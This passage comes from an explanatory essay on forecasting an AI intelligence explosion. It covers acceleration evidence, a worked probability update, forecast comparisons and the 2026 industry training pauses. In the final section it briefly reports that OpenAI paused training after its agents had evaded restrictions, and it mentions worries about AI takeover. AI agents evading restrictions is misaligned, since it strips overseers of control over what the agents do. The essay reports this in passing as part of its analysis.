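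For work that is hard to check, companies could repeat the test of agents on unpublished research questions. Specialists could judge each new model's work without knowing whether a person or an AI produced it. A rising acceptance rate would be much better evidence of research ability than another near-perfect benchmark score. It would suggest that early automation is more likely, but it would not show whether the feedback loop could then sustain itself.

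### What companies could publish

AI companies already hold most of the missing data. Cunningham and colleagues ask them for three things in particular:

- how fast algorithmic efficiency has grown, which outsiders cannot calculate without knowing the training compute of models released since 2024
- how research spending divides among staff, data, experiments and running AI
- what share of technical advances AI has produced

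Companies could also report the start and end dates of their training runs, and scores for unreleased models. Chan and colleagues want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report such indicators to governments and outside auditors in a standard form. They say current reporting laws either don't properly cover AI research inside companies or don't specify what to report.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has promised a report with the company's own analysis of its pace, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted METR's assessment because the details could help competitors. That reason is sound for training methods but much weaker for the items above. A competitor would not learn how to train a better model from finding out, for example, that Anthropic spends a fifth of its research budget on running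 AI.

Public evidence may become less informative as AI improves. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer in 2025, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and a fifth expected companies to release them. If companies keep these models in-house, AI progress could accelerate well before any public benchmark shows it.

### A worked update

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance of an explosion by some date. The chance of visible acceleration within a year is 60% if the explosion will happen by that date and 10% if it won't.

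Out of 100 such cases, an explosion is coming in 50, and acceleration is visible in 30 of those. It is also visible in 5 of the 50 cases where no explosion is coming. Seeing acceleration therefore raises the probability of an explosion from 50% to 30 out of 35, or about 86%. An explosion is still coming in 20 of the 65 cases without visible acceleration, so not seeing it lowers the probability to about 31%.

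The result depends heavily on the 10%, the chance of a false alarm.

| Chance of acceleration if no explosion is coming | Probability after seeing acceleration | Probability after not seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 31% |
| 30% | 67% | 36% |
| 50% | 55% | 44% |

For the 2026 data, 10% is probably too low. Coding agents could speed up research once by taking over routine work, and the pace would then settle at a higher level. A total can also accelerate when none of its parts do. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) gives the example of combined revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. It grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose.

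The starting probability matters just as much. A forecaster who began at 10% would reach only 40% after seeing acceleration. Forecasters can also easily count the same evidence twice. Two acceleration reports based on separate data could justify going from 50% to 86% and then to 97%, but two articles about the same METR assessment could not.

Forecasters should also decide in advance what counts as visible acceleration, which is difficult even with internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

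In early data, a loop that will run away looks much like one that will fade. If progress began at 15 ECI points a year, then after the first doubling of efficiency it would be about 17 points a year in the growth model's runaway example (β = 0.4) and 13 in the fading one (β = 0.8). The uncertainty in real measurements is far larger than this gap. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. On a baseline of 15 points, that is 16 to 44 points a year. After five doublings, the two examples would be easy to tell apart, at 30 and 7.5 points a year, but even the faster one would take nearly four years to get there.

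### Forecasts in late 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published one of the boldest forecasts a few days after METR's assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. Roughly, this means AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI would be better than top experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

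Most other forecasts are about AI's general ability rather than AI research. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The forecasting website Metaculus has questions about two versions of general AI. The weaker version must pass a Turing test, a pronoun test like the Winograd Schema Challenge, a school mathematics exam and a video game test. The stronger version must pass a harder Turing test and assemble a complicated model car. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers.

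| Forecast | Milestone | Condition | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Probably 2027 |
| Chan and colleagues, September 2026 | AI automates months-long AI research projects | Recent trend continues | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Weaker general AI | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Stronger general AI, with robotics | None | October 2032 |
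| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | It happens before 2100 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | No major disruption to science | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, late 2023 | Machines can fully automate every occupation | No major disruption to science | 2116 |

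None of these is a forecast of an intelligence explosion. A superhuman AI researcher could exist without causing one, and general AI could arrive through ordinary progress.

Different definitions explain part of the spread in dates. The Metaculus date of 2032 is for AI that can assemble a model car, which AI research doesn't require, so it doesn't contradict a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Wording also affects forecasts. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, yet the AI Impacts survey's dates for the two are 69 years apart. Some forecasts are also conditional. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave general AI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and their median of 2050 assumes that it does, so they gave it only about a 40% chance of arriving by 2050.

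The forecasts from the AI Futures Project and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey differ mostly because of disagreement about how fast AI will improve, not because of their definitions. The AI Futures Project expects AI to beat top experts at virtually all tasks decades before the survey's forecast for AI that beats the 90th percentile in non-physical occupations, which is a lower standard. The survey took place before METR's assessment, which may have changed some answers.

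The AI Futures Project's methods give similar dates partly because nearly all of them depend on data from Anthropic, so their agreement supports the project's date less than it seems to. Extending the recent growth in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's automation levels gives late 2027, and extending staff-reported productivity gains gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimates, gives a median of February 2027.

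They also depend on how one interprets METR's result. Lifland and colleagues infer that AI now speeds up progress 1.7-fold, which fits a 1.9-fold acceleration if AI accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. But Lorica reports that METR's estimate falls to 1.4-fold if the analysis includes other companies' models. The same calculation would then give a speed-up of about 1.3-fold, the top of the 1.15–1.3 range that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to thezvi.

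Some people who take the danger seriously think 2027 is too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50% and worries that others are overreacting. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a consensus, even among people who fear an AI takeover, that extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

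### How earlier forecasts have fared

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecast dates several times. Its *AI 2027* scenario of April 2025 described fully autonomous coding and then an intelligence explosion by 2027, but Kokotajlo later said the team's own estimates were already somewhat longer at publication, according to Dnes.bg's *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага*. In December 2025 the group's new model gave May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence, according to *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026). The group then moved its dates earlier again.

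In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) define an automated coder as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median forecast for its arrival moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizons were doubling faster than he had thought. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and said it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an automated coder. Three months later, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

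In December 2025 the group expected an automated coder in 2031, but by the following November it expected the more demanding superhuman researcher in 2027. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is reasonable, but a forecast that can move four years in eleven months is uncertain by at least several years. In its most aggressive forecast, the group had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one it inferred from METR's assessment. A well-calibrated forecaster would be that surprised about once in 25 forecasts, so one surprise doesn't discredit the model. However, Lifland and colleagues could not determine why the model had been wrong, and they still used a filtered version of it to produce one of their new dates.

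Sceptics have also been too confident. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Marcus took Kokotajlo's longer estimates as support for his own view and declared that artificial general intelligence was not coming in Donald Trump's second term. Nobody can score that prediction until January 2029, and it may well be right. But Kokotajlo's estimates no longer support it, because he has returned to 2027.

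Over a longer period, forecasts have erred in both directions. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine too early, in the twentieth century, while Davis expected slow progress on tasks that AI soon mastered. Recent forecasts of test scores have tended to be too low, and the Forecasting Research Institute has said that benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. No one has a record of predicting intelligence explosions, because none has happened. Success at predicting benchmarks is useful evidence about when AI might automate research, but it is little evidence about what would happen afterwards.

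### What the pauses of 2026 change

In 2026, AI companies began to slow their own work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning and a longer delay to the company's largest planned training run, which ended on 28 August. In September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown that month. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed.

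A pause in AI development may delay an explosion by less time than the pause lasts. If the world's stock of AI chips kept growing at its recent rate, companies that stopped training for six months could restart with about 1.8 times as many chips. If only one company stops, its competitors can carry on. A pause would matter more during an explosion, because if AI research were running at ten times its former speed, a one-month pause would hold back as much progress as used to take ten months.

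The possibility of a deliberate slowdown also changes the odds. Suppose a superhuman AI researcher has a 55% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and that a slowdown has a 30% chance of happening. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 20%, or about 45%. A forecaster could therefore say that the milestone will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody slows down, but that it probably won't when the chance of a slowdown is included.

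Pauses do not settle whether an explosion is technically possible. Scores may level off if training stops, but that would not be evidence of a technical limit, just as the funding cuts that followed Lighthill's survey were not. A company's decision to pause also does not show that the feedback loop works. OpenAI paused after its agents had evaded restrictions, which they could do without being able to design better AI.

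Pauses make forecasts harder to score. The AI Futures Project's date for a superhuman AI researcher assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If 2027 ends without such a researcher, people will disagree about whether a few weeks of paused training was a substantial slowdown. Forecasters could avoid that argument by stating now how long a pause must last, and how many of the leading companies must join it, for the forecast to no longer apply.
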